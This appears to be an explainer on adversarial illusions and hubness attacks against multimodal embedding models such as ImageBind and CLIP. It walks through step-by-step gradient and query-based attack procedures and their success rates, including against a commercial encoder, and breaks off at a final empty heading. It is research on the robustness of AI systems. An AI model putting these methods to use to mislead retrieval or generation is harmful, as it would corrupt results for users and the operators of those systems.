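# Cross-modal adversarial illusions and hubness attacks in joint embedding spaces

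## Joint embedding spaces and how search works in them

A joint embedding space is a mathematical space in which a computer can compare a photograph, a sound and a sentence directly. A neural network called an encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Developers train encoders so that inputs with related meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. A photograph of a dog, a recording of a bark and the words "a dog barking" get similar embeddings, although their raw data are very different. Search engines, classifiers and image generators use these spaces, as does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model uses search results to answer.

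An attacker who can choose where an input is embedded can mislead all of these systems, often with changes to an image or sound that people barely notice. In an adversarial illusion, the altered input is embedded next to one unrelated concept, so software might treat a picture of a dog as a picture of a church. An adversarial hub is embedded close to thousands of search queries, so searches on many subjects return it. Both attacks exploit how developers train these spaces and how searches rank items in them.

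### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most systems rescale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product and the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2cos. The nearest item is therefore also the one with the highest cosine. The cosine between the embeddings of two inputs is called their alignment. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, call alignment organic when the two inputs share a meaning, as a photograph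 and its caption do.

Different kinds of input, or modalities, come to share one space through contrastive training. The developer takes a batch of N matching pairs, for instance photographs with their captions, and computes the cosine of every photograph with every caption. Training adjusts the encoders to raise the N cosines of the true pairs and lower the N² − N others. For photograph embeddings $x_i$ and caption embeddings $y_i$, all of length 1, the quantity to reduce (the loss) is

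$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption among the N in the batch. The temperature τ is positive, and a low τ turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. A symmetric loss is used for picking the right photograph for each caption, and training minimizes the average of the two losses.

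Two pairs in the plane show the effect. Each cell holds a cosine:

| | "a dog" (0.8, 0.6) | "sea waves" (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Photograph of waves (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With τ = 0.1, each photograph's own caption has a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the two captions were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.12, the loss would rise to 2.13, and training would move each caption back towards its own photograph.

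The contrastive loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Subtracting 0.5 from all four cells leaves it unchanged, so training never requires a photograph and its caption to be close in absolute terms. In ImageBind, a widely used model, Zhang and colleagues measured an average organic alignment of only 0.29 between images and their labels, against 0.09 between images and random labels. At a temperature of 1/100, a lead of 0.2 makes the right caption about 485 million times as probable as a given wrong one, so training has little left to correct. Because the maximum is 1, an attacker has room to craft an input that aligns with a target much more closely than real matches usually do.

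### CLIP, AudioCLIP and ImageBind

CLIP made this recipe standard. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. They also learned the temperature during training. Their best model correctly classified 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

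*AudioCLIP* (Guzhov, Raue and colleagues, 2021) added a sound encoder to a version of CLIP. Its training data came from AudioSet, a collection of about 1.8 million video clips with labels from 527 classes. It had one loss term for text and images, one for text and sounds, and one for images and sounds, so it learned directly which words go with which sounds.

In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) built a joint embedding space for six modalities (images and video, text, sound, depth, heat images and motion-sensor readings) by pairing each of the other five only with images. They took the image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and kept them fixed. They trained the sound encoder to match a video's soundtrack to its frames. This training pulls a bark towards pictures of dogs, which already align with the word "dog". The bark and the word therefore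 also align, though no training example paired sound with text. Girdhar and colleagues call this emergent alignment.

In a search of 796 recordings from the AudioCaps collection using written captions, ImageBind put the right recording first for 9.3% of the captions and among the first ten for 42.3%, where chance would give about 0.1% and 1.3%. Geometry alone does not guarantee such a result, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.29 with a third, an angle of 73 degrees, can be as much as 146 degrees apart. Researchers have nonetheless observed emergent alignment again. Tonmoy and Hoque (2026), in *Fusion Embedding*, aligned sound only with text, on top of a model that already related text to images, and found that searches between sounds and images then worked too.

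### The modality gap

Joint spaces do not mix their modalities evenly. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions, and they defined the modality gap as the difference between the centres of the two groups:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

For 5,000 photographs and their captions, Δ had a length of 0.82, in a space where no two points can be more than 2 apart.

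Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to the start of training. An encoder with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders start with different cones. Contrastive training at a low temperature then keeps the cones apart. When they removed the gap before training a small CLIP model, it grew back from 0.04 to 0.75. The cause is still in dispute. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the separation appears even in an idealised set-up without these starting conditions, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several competing explanations, including too little training and captions that carry less information than the images. It also notes that closing the gap after training can make a model worse at its tasks. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal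 representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common in CLIP-type models.

The gap between image and text embeddings has little effect on ordinary text-to-image search. If every image embedding has the same offset, the offset changes every score for a given query by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the gap describes the embeddings of natural inputs, and an altered image's embedding can move off the image side.

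### What programs do with an embedding

A search system holds a gallery, the stored items it can return, and encodes it once, in advance. When a user submits a query, the system encodes it, computes its cosine similarity with every gallery item, and ranks the items from highest to lowest. Large systems use approximations to avoid comparing the query with every item. Some items, called hubs, rank high for far more queries than their content justifies.

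Zero-shot classification is the same operation with class names as the gallery, so nobody has to train a classifier for the new classes. The program encodes "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a church" and so on, and assigns the image to the class with the highest cosine similarity.

Generative models can also take an embedding as input. Girdhar and colleagues fed ImageBind's sound embeddings into a version of the image generator DALL-E 2, in place of the CLIP embeddings it was built for, and got plausible pictures of whatever made the sound. PandaGPT, a language model that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, takes an ImageBind embedding and describes it in words. In all of these uses, the later program uses only the vector, not the original file. If the vector is wrong, the output will be wrong too, and a person looking at the original picture will not see why.

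Researchers score a search by recall at k, or R@k, the share of queries for which the right item appears among the first k results. Median rank is the middle value of the right item's position over all queries. If the right items for five queries appear at positions 1, 2, 4, 9 and 60, then R@1 is 20%, R@5 is 60%, R@10 is 80% and the median rank is 4. In an attack, the attacker's item is counted as the right one, so an R@1 of 80% means that it is the first result for four queries in five.

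### Embedding models in 2026

Scores have risen a good deal since ImageBind, which reached an R@1 of 9.3% on AudioCaps. *e5-omni* (2026) reports 37.7%, though the test sets may differ in size, and a larger gallery makes the task harder. Architectures have changed too, although some new models still have a separate encoder for each modality, as CLIP and ImageBind do. In *EBind*, Broadbent, Cohen and colleagues (2025) join five encoders, for images, text, video, sound and 3D shapes, into a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they could train on a single graphics processor within hours.

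The larger developers have mostly moved to a single network for all types of input. Choi and Duerig (2026) announced Google's Gemini Embedding 2 in March, in a post of the same name. It puts text, images, video, sound and documents into one space. In the paper *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the Gemini language model, average its outputs over the whole input and project the average to 3,072 numbers. They train with a contrastive loss of the same form as CLIP's, adding some hard examples, and report an R@1 of 62.9% for finding photographs from captions in MSCOCO. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026), whose model covers images, video and scanned documents, reported first place among such models on the MMEB-v2 leaderboard in August, with a score of 80.6. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) builds on a language model that handles sound and video natively, and argues against adding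 those abilities to a text model afterwards.

Some researchers favor adding new modalities to an existing model because this leaves the original intact. In *Omni-Embed-Mini*, Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026) keep a text encoder fixed and train the rest of the model to map speech, sound, images, video and documents into its embedding space. The full model has 0.9 billion parameters. ImageBind, with its fixed OpenCLIP encoders, was an early example of this reuse, which means that many products may depend on the same few encoders.

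Some models store many vectors per item because a single vector loses detail, such as one cell in a table on a crowded page. *OmniEVIE* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps up to 128 short vectors for each page, image or video. For each word or fragment of the query, it finds the best match among an item's vectors, then adds up those best matches to get the item's score. Other systems search with one vector and use a slower model to re-rank the top results. Even OmniEVIE first narrows the candidates using one average vector per item, so an item has to do well in that comparison before the system compares its full set of vectors.

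### Small changes and how attackers find them

An attacker who wants changes to an image or sound to go unnoticed must keep them small. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any single pixel or sound value may change. A common choice for images is ε = 16/255. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by at most 16, about 6% of the range.

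The standard method for searching within that budget is projected gradient descent. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ the target text, $f$ the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, and $\delta$ the change to the image.

1. Start with δ at zero, or at faint random noise.
2. Encode the altered image and compute the loss $1-\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(y))$, which is small when the image aligns with the target.
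3. Compute the gradient of this loss, which tells for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Cut back any change larger than ε, and any pixel value outside the valid range. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2.

In the most common version, steps 3 to 5 come down to one line:

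$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and is pushed upwards every round moves to 0.51, then 0.52, and so on until it stops at 0.563. Zhang and colleagues ran 7,500 rounds for their strongest attacks. The procedure works like ordinary training, except that the attacker holds the encoder fixed and adjusts the data instead.

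Step 3 requires the encoder's weights. An attacker with full (white-box) access has them. Anyone can have this access to CLIP, ImageBind or OmniEVIE, because their developers published the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the target's weights, so they run the procedure on a surrogate, a similar model that is open to inspection, and rely on the result working on the target too. With query-only access, the attacker can submit inputs and read the embeddings or scores that come back, and has to find a good change by trial and error. An outsider who uses Gemini Embedding 2 through Google's paid interface has only query access. Zhang and colleagues also combine the last two approaches by refining a surrogate's result with queries.

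### Being close to many points at once

The loss above has one target. An attacker who wants to come up in thousands of searches needs an embedding that is close to thousands of queries on average, and a short identity gives the best place for it. Take points $v_1,\dots,v_n$ with mean $m$, and any other point $z$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z-v_i\|^2=\|z-m\|^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i-m\|^2$$

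This follows from writing each $z-v_i$ as $(z-m)+(m-v_i)$ and expanding the square. The cross terms average to $2(z-m)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(m-v_i)$, which is zero because the differences from a mean add up to zero. The remaining terms are the right-hand side. The last of them is the spread of the cloud and does not depend on $z$, so the average squared distance falls only when $z$ moves closer to the mean.

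The corners of a rectangle at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2) and (0, 2) have a mean of (2, 1). Their spread, which is their average squared distance to that mean, is 5. The squared distances from the point (5, 5) to the corners are 50, 26, 10 and 34, which average 30. That average equals the point's squared distance to the mean, 25, plus the spread, 5.

For vectors of length 1 there is a matching fact about cosines. Each cosine is a dot product, and an average of dot products is the dot product with the average:

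$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z\cdot v_i=z\cdot m$$

The best $z$ of length 1 points along $m$, and its average cosine equals the length of $m$. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0.28, 0.96) and (0, 1) have a mean of (0.56, 0.56). The unit vector in that direction, (0.71, 0.71), has an average cosine of 0.79 with the four. The outer two vectors average only 0.56 and the inner two 0.69, even though each average includes the vector's cosine of 1 with itself. But an item with a high average does not rank first in every search. If all four vectors were in the gallery, a query at (1, 0) would still be closer to (0.96, 0.28) than to (0.71, 0.71).

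An attacker could gain more the more tightly the queries cluster. Liang and colleagues encoded 5,000 captions with CLIP's text network and found an average cosine of 0.51 between pairs of them. For a set that large, the squared length of their mean embedding is almost exactly the average pairwise cosine, so the mean has a length of about 0.71. A vector in its direction would have an average cosine of 0.71 with the 5,000 captions, more than twice the 0.29 that Zhang and colleagues measured between images and their own labels in ImageBind. The comparison is only rough, because the two figures come from different models and Liang and colleagues took theirs from the network's final layer.

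## How an image or sound is made to match an unrelated concept

Making an input match one target is a simpler problem than making it come up in thousands of searches. Zhang and colleagues call an input altered to match one target an adversarial illusion. It must look or sound like the original to a person, and its embedding must lie next to that of a target the attacker chose from another modality. In one example, they aligned a Magritte painting of an apple with the sentence "Everything we see hides another thing." People still see the apple, but a program that uses the painting's embedding receives one close to the sentence's.

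In experiments, the perturbation budget stands in for the first condition. It is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, but Zhang and colleagues checked it indirectly by giving images altered by up to 16/255 to a separate classifier that does not use ImageBind. The classifier still assigned the original label to 77% of them, compared with 85% before the change, and assigned the target label to none.

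### How illusions differ from other attacks

An attacker can make an illusion with only the encoder and a target, without a list of classes. An ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, is a small change that makes one classifier give a wrong label. The attacker computes it from that classifier's outputs, so it depends on the classifier's list of classes.

Some attacks on encoders have no target. For example, *AdvCLIP*, a 2023 attack on models such as CLIP, pushes an image's embedding away from the embeddings of the clean inputs it should match. A search may then fail to find the image, but the attacker does not control where the embedding ends up.

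An illusion works on an encoder that nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor requires the attacker to tamper with the training data or the model so that the finished encoder misbehaves on certain inputs.

Visible text can also mislead CLIP. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced the image generator unCLIP, includes a photograph of an apple with a note reading "iPod" stuck to it. Given three labels, CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith". Anyone can see the note, so this fails the first condition for an illusion. It arguably fails the second as well, because when unCLIP generated new pictures from the same embedding, they showed apples and never an iPod. The note changed CLIP's top label, but the embedding still contained most of the information about the apple.

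### One optimisation from start to finish

The attacker minimises the loss from the previous section, $1-\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(y))$, without exceeding the budget ε. The input and the target can come from any two modalities, so $f$ now stands for the input's encoder and $g$ for the target's.

Suppose the input is a photograph of a dog and the target is "A photo of a church." The attacker encodes the target sentence only once, because it never changes. ImageBind gives random pairs like this one an average cosine similarity of 0.09, so the loss starts at about 0.91 and the embeddings are 85 degrees apart. After 7,500 rounds of projected gradient descent with a budget of 16/255, the average cosine similarity is 0.96, the loss is 0.04 and the angle is 17 degrees.

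It may seem odd that such faint changes can move an embedding so far. The explanation is that there are very many of them. ImageBind reads an image as 224 × 224 pixels with three colours each, or 150,528 values. If $s_i$ is the slope of the cosine with respect to value $i$, a small change δ raises the cosine by about

$$\sum_i s_i\,\delta_i\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i |s_i|$$

and the attacker reaches the upper limit by moving every value by the full ε in its favourable direction. With a budget of just 1/255, Zhang and colleagues raised the average cosine from 0.09 to 0.57. If the encoder were linear, that would take an average slope of only 0.0008. In other words, moving one colour value across its entire range would shift the cosine by less than a thousandth. Real encoders are not linear, which is why the attacker recomputes the slopes every round, but the sum still builds up in the same way.

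Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, ran a similar search with a slightly different loss, half the squared distance between the two embeddings. Its gradient is approximately

$$J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-g(y)\big)$$

where $J$ holds the slope of every embedding coordinate with respect to every pixel value. The gradient therefore tends to be large when the image is far from its target, which helps the search to get going from any starting picture. There are also about 147 pixel values for each of ImageBind's 1,024 embedding coordinates, so the search has many ways to make progress. Their method was not sensitive to the step size. With a step of 0.001 it converged in around 40,000 rounds, and with 0.09 in around 8,000.

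The same method works on sounds. Zhang and colleagues took a recording of a barking dog and moved its embedding towards that of a text about a classical concert. As the cosine similarity between the two embeddings rose, the programs that used the recording's embedding gradually shifted from treating the recording as a dog to treating it as a concert.

### Results with full access to the encoder

For each of their main tests, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random examples from a dataset and shuffled the pairs, so that every input got a random target. This is harder than causing just any error. They had full access to the weights of ImageBind and AudioCLIP. For images from ImageNet, an attack succeeded if zero-shot classification chose the target label:

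| Input | ImageBind alignment | ImageBind success | AudioCLIP alignment | AudioCLIP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with its true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered, with a random target | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Altered by up to 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Altered by up to 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Altered by up to 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |
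| Altered by up to 32/255 | 0.97 | 100% | 0.81 | 100% |

In the first row, success means the model chose the correct label. Both models gave the attacker's label to an altered image more reliably than they gave the correct label to an ordinary one. Even the smallest budget, which allows each colour value to change by one level out of 255, produced about twice the alignment of a true pair.

The attack on ImageBind needed larger changes for sounds. On recordings from AudioSet, a budget of 0.005 produced the target label in 13% of cases, 0.01 in 67% and 0.05 in all of them. In caption search on AudioCaps, the target caption ranked first for 48% of the altered recordings at 0.01 and 99% at 0.05, compared with 13% for true pairs. The attack therefore also works where the alignment between sound and text is only emergent. AudioCLIP, which was trained on pairs of sound and text, was easier to fool.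 A budget of 0.005 gave a success rate of 93% in classification and 90% in caption search.

The limits on how much the attack could change a sound are not really comparable between the two models. AudioCLIP takes the sound wave itself, while ImageBind takes a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, and the attack changed the values in that picture. An attacker who had to give ImageBind a sound file would need to turn the altered spectrogram back into sound.

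The thermal images had only two possible labels, "Person" and "Street", and ImageBind chose the wrong one for 32% of unaltered images. The attack raised this to 87% with a budget of 4/255 and to 100% with 8/255. Alignment stayed lower than for ordinary photographs, at 0.42 with a budget of 16/255. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because a thermal image has one channel instead of three, which leaves the attacker fewer values to change.

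They also tested two programs that generate content from ImageBind embeddings. BindDiffusion, which is built on unCLIP, generated pictures from the altered images' embeddings, and a separate classifier labelled them. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the target was the classifier's first choice for 64% of the pictures and among its first five for 92%. For pictures generated from the unaltered images' embeddings, the original label was the first choice only 42% of the time and among the first five only 64%, so the generator probably causes much of the attack's shortfall. It is a little unclear how the examples were selected, because the paper also states that this test used only sources for which generation worked on the clean input.

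To test alignment with text, the researchers aligned heat images with "A criminal with a gun" and asked PandaGPT what was in each image. They embedded the heat images with ImageBind's encoder for ordinary photographs, because PandaGPT handles heat-image embeddings badly. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer described anything unsafe. In the paper's table, 68% of the answers did, compared with none for the unaltered images, though the running text gives 64%. This test is looser than the one for pictures, since an answer could count as unsafe without mentioning a criminal or a gun.

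Salman and colleagues independently confirmed the basic result on ImageBind. They altered ImageNet images to match 992 short toxic comments, and ImageBind classified every image as the intended comment. They set no fixed limit on the size of the changes. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.09 for comments of one word piece, which is more than 16/255, and 0.03 for comments of three. Most values changed far less. The average signal-to-noise ratios of 43 to 47 decibels correspond to a typical error of one or two levels out of 255. They also altered web photographs of a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel so that ImageBind classified all five as "speed limit 70".

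Later papers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) describes models such as ImageBind as vulnerable and proposes cleaning inputs with a generative model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls the shared embedding space a critical vulnerability and uses illusions as its first example.

### Why an illusion can beat a true match

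As the previous section explained, contrastive training leaves true pairs with low cosine similarity, which leaves room for an attacker's input to be closer to a target than the target's true match is. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) makes the same inference about CLIP and links this room to the modality gap.

An experiment by Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, makes the point nicely. They took 50,000 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random caption as its target, and allowed changes of up to 8/255. For one version of CLIP, the average cosines with the target caption were:

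| Image | Cosine with the target caption |
|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph, unaltered | 0.14 |
| Picture that an image generator drew from the caption | 0.31 |
| Photograph altered to match that generated picture | 0.30 |
| Photograph altered to match the caption directly | 0.57 |

An attacker who imitates a genuine picture of the target gets a genuine picture's modest score. Aiming at the caption itself removes that ceiling, because the search can move the embedding to places where ordinary images never land. (This also makes it conspicuous, which some detection methods exploit.)

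When an illusion is aligned closely enough with its target label, another label is very unlikely to match it better. An illusion with a cosine of 0.96 is 17 degrees from its target. By the triangle inequality for angles, another label can be closer to the illusion only if it is within 34 degrees of the target, which requires a cosine above 0.83 between the two labels. A photograph with a cosine of 0.29 to its label is 73 degrees away, so the same limit is 146 degrees, which rules out almost no other labels.

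### Why the attack reaches programs the attacker never saw

Let $h$ be any program that works from the embedding alone. If $f(x+\delta)$ is close to $g(y)$, then $h(f(x+\delta))$ will usually be close to $h(g(y))$. The attacker does not need to know $h$, and $h$ need not exist yet when they make the illusion. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the attack task-agnostic. Salman and colleagues likewise argue that anything built on top of the embeddings cannot distinguish two inputs whose embeddings match.

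The target can come from a modality that the program does not accept as input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an app for blind users that takes a photograph and describes it aloud. An attacker can align a photograph with any sentence and so change the spoken description, even though the app has no text input.

How close the altered input's embedding must be to the target's depends on the program that uses it. A classifier is fooled if the target matches better than the other labels, but a generator must be able to draw or describe the target from the embedding. When Zhang and colleagues could only query ImageBind, their attack reached an average alignment of 0.26. That fooled classification in 98% of cases, but the target was never the top label for a generated picture.

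Placing an image close to a word also does not guarantee that it is close to the matching sounds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. They made image illusions without using any sounds, then compared the images with recordings of the target. On ImageBind, only about 9% succeeded in classification, and about the same share succeeded in search. The rates on LanguageBind and One-PEACE were between 5% and 14%. Weak organic alignment is a likely reason for the ImageBind result. True pairs of sounds and labels from AudioSet have an average cosine of only 0.11 in ImageBind, so an image placed right beside the word "dog" can still be far from a bark.

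### Matching a picture of the target

CrossFire, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (Dou, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses a different kind of target, made by converting the target text into the modality of the input. To make a photograph match "A huge tiger", the attack generates an image of a huge tiger with Stable Diffusion and then aligns the photograph with that image. For sounds it uses a sound generator, Stable Audio. It minimises the squared distance between the two normalised embeddings, which amounts to maximising their cosine, so the objective is essentially the one above with a new target vector. Zhao and colleagues had tried both kinds of target for images a year earlier.

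CrossFire worked much better on generators than aiming directly at the text, as Zhang's group had done. With ImageNet photographs altered by up to 16/255, CrossFire led BindDiffusion to draw a tiger in 98% of cases and PandaGPT to include the word "tiger" in its text in 87%. When Dou and colleagues tried the direct method, they got 51% and 47%. With AudioCaps recordings altered by up to 0.05, CrossFire reached 94% for pictures and 86% for text, compared with 76% and 51% for the direct method.

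Dou and colleagues explain this by the modality gap. In ImageBind, a real photograph of a tiger had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the generated tiger but only 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger". A photograph that imitates the generated tiger therefore ends up nearer to real tigers. Results for unCLIP, a generator trained to draw from image embeddings, support this explanation. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* reports that unCLIP can also draw from text embeddings, but less well. Its FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, was 16.55 with text embeddings and 7.99 when another network first converted the text into an image embedding.

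These success rates come from an easy test. The main experiments used one target for images and one for sounds, and the classifier used to evaluate the pictures had only ten possible labels, nearly all of them other animals. With "A dog is playing ball" as the target and a budget of 16/255, CrossFire got both the dog and the ball into 56% of the pictures and 14% of the texts, compared with 26% and 4% when aiming directly at the text.

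CrossFire's advantage disappears when a program compares the image with text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put altered images into a gallery and searched it with written queries. Images made with CrossFire never ranked first on any of the three models or two datasets, while images aimed directly at a text ranked first for between 10% and 86% of the queries. The cosines in the table above may explain this. An image that imitates a picture of the target scores about 0.30 with the caption, no better than the genuine pictures it has to outrank. An attacker who knows nothing about the program therefore still has to choose between imitating a picture, which suits generators, and aiming at a text, which suits text search.

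### What happens when the target is reworded

Attackers rarely know the exact words a user will type or a classifier's owner will choose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe an image made to match "A photo of an elephant" that ranked first for that query but dropped sharply for "A walking elephant". To measure this effect, they made illusions with one set of texts, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 rounds, and tested them with a separate set on the same subjects.

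On ImageBind, illusions were still classified as the target class in 77% of ImageNet cases, but in text searches of MSCOCO photographs they ranked first for only 20% of the reworded queries. When the attacker knew only that the query would contain the word "boat", they ranked first 12.5% of the time. Altered sounds succeeded every time in classification but in only 0.3% of searches.

Much of this follows from the geometry of averages. If an illusion has the same embedding as one wording, its cosine with another wording equals the cosine between the two wordings. For random wordings of one subject, the average cosine is the squared length of their mean embedding, as it was for the captions in the previous section. The more the wordings differ, the shorter that mean is and the lower the illusion's average score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that search queries about one subject vary more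 than prompts for one class, which fits the larger losses in search.

Choosing the target text more carefully helps only a little. In a test on three common subjects, illusions aimed at a random caption ranked first for 14% of the reworded queries. Aiming at the most central of 5,000 captions raised this to 18%. Attacks that work better on reworded queries aim at many captions at once.

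## Attacking encoders whose weights are hidden

In most results so far, the attacker had the encoder's weights. Companies that sell embeddings usually keep the weights on their own servers, so an outsider cannot compute the gradient needed for projected gradient descent. The outsider can instead transfer an illusion from a surrogate, search by sending queries to the hidden encoder, or use a hybrid attack that starts the query search from an illusion made on surrogates. Zhang and colleagues tried all three, and their experiments are still the main evidence on how well each works for illusions.

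### Transfer from surrogates

An illusion made on one surrogate may depend on quirks that no other model shares, so attackers often optimise against several surrogates at once. For K surrogates with image encoders $f_k$ and text encoders $g_k$, Zhang and colleagues minimise the average of the individual losses:

$$L_{\text{transfer}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1-\cos\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,g_k(y)\big)\Big)$$

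Each cosine compares two embeddings from the same model, so the surrogates can use different embedding spaces, even ones with different numbers of dimensions. The attack ran for 300 rounds with a budget of 16/255, switching surrogates between rounds.

They used two versions of OpenCLIP as surrogates. One is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. The other is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which builds up its view of a picture from small neighbouring regions. The table gives the share of altered images that each target model classified as the attacker's label:

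| Surrogate | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

ImageBind uses OpenCLIP's image and text encoders, so ImageBind and the OpenCLIP ViT may be nearly or exactly the same network for this test, which would explain the 100% scores between them. AudioCLIP is based on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The ensemble in the last row therefore contained a model closely related to each target. Its success shows that one image can fool two dissimilar encoders at once, but not that the image would fool a third encoder unrelated to either.

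The table's AudioCLIP results are for a partly trained checkpoint that the developers released for compatibility with CLIP. Illusions did not transfer to the final checkpoint, although it has the same architecture and descends from the same model.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same four models with a budget of 8/255 and found a very different pattern. Illusions transferred at rates between 25% and 35% in all twelve directions, with no visible divide between ViT and ResNet. Aiming at many wordings of the target at once raised every rate, to between 31% and 44%. The smaller budget could explain why illusions no longer transferred perfectly between ImageBind and the OpenCLIP ViT, but it cannot explain why transfer between ViT and ResNet models rose from nearly nothing to about 30%. Their table has no figure for unaltered images, so some of that 30%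 may be chance. Until someone reconciles the two experiments, the sharp divide in the 2023 table is probably best read as specific to the checkpoints and settings used there.

### Searching with queries alone

An attacker with no surrogate can still measure how close an altered image is to the target, as long as the interface returns embeddings. Zhang and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020. In outline, it works as follows:

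1. Start with a pattern of changes within the budget, such as stripes of +ε and −ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position in the image, and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε, at random for each colour.
3. Send the altered image to the encoder and compute the loss from the embedding that comes back.
4. Keep the new square if the loss fell, and otherwise put the old values back.
5. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

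Each query tests one guess, while a single gradient gives the attacker the effect on alignment of a small change to each of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageBind input. Average alignment reached 0.96 after 7,500 rounds with gradients, but only 0.37 after 100,000 queries without them.

The attacker can improve the search by also using labels that describe neither the image nor the target. Zhang and colleagues describe a loss that rewards closeness to the target $y_t$ and penalises closeness to this set of other labels, $Y_{nt}$. Written out to match that description, the quantity to minimise is

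$$-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(y_t)\big)+\log\sum_{y\in Y_{nt}}\exp\Big(\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(y)\big)\Big)$$

The second term helps because a classifier picks the label with the highest cosine, so lowering the other labels' cosines is as useful as raising the target's. The term weights those labels fairly evenly because the formula has no temperature. A label with a cosine of 0.30 gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one at 0.09.

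The results below all use a budget of 16/255. Titan is a commercial embedding model that Amazon sells through an interface:

| Target encoder | Alignment of true pairs | Alignment of illusions | Classified as the target | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, stopping early | 0.29 | 0.26 | 98% | 18,942 |
| ImageBind, full search | 0.29 | 0.37 | 98% | 100,000 |
| AudioCLIP | 0.14 | 0.17 | 100% | 4,112 |
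| Titan, queries only | 0.47 | 0.40 | 30% | 20,919 |
| Titan, hybrid | 0.47 | 0.42 | 42% | 18,019 |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also ran Square Attack, but tested the illusions on wordings that the attacker had not used. After 20,000 queries, ImageBind classified 60% of the images as the target, up from 33% after 10,000. Retrieval was much harder, with only 12% of the images ranking first for reworded MSCOCO queries on ImageBind, though aiming at many captions at once raised that to 42%. Square Attack can therefore also carry out this more general attack with the same number of queries.

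### Why a weak match fools a classifier but not a generator

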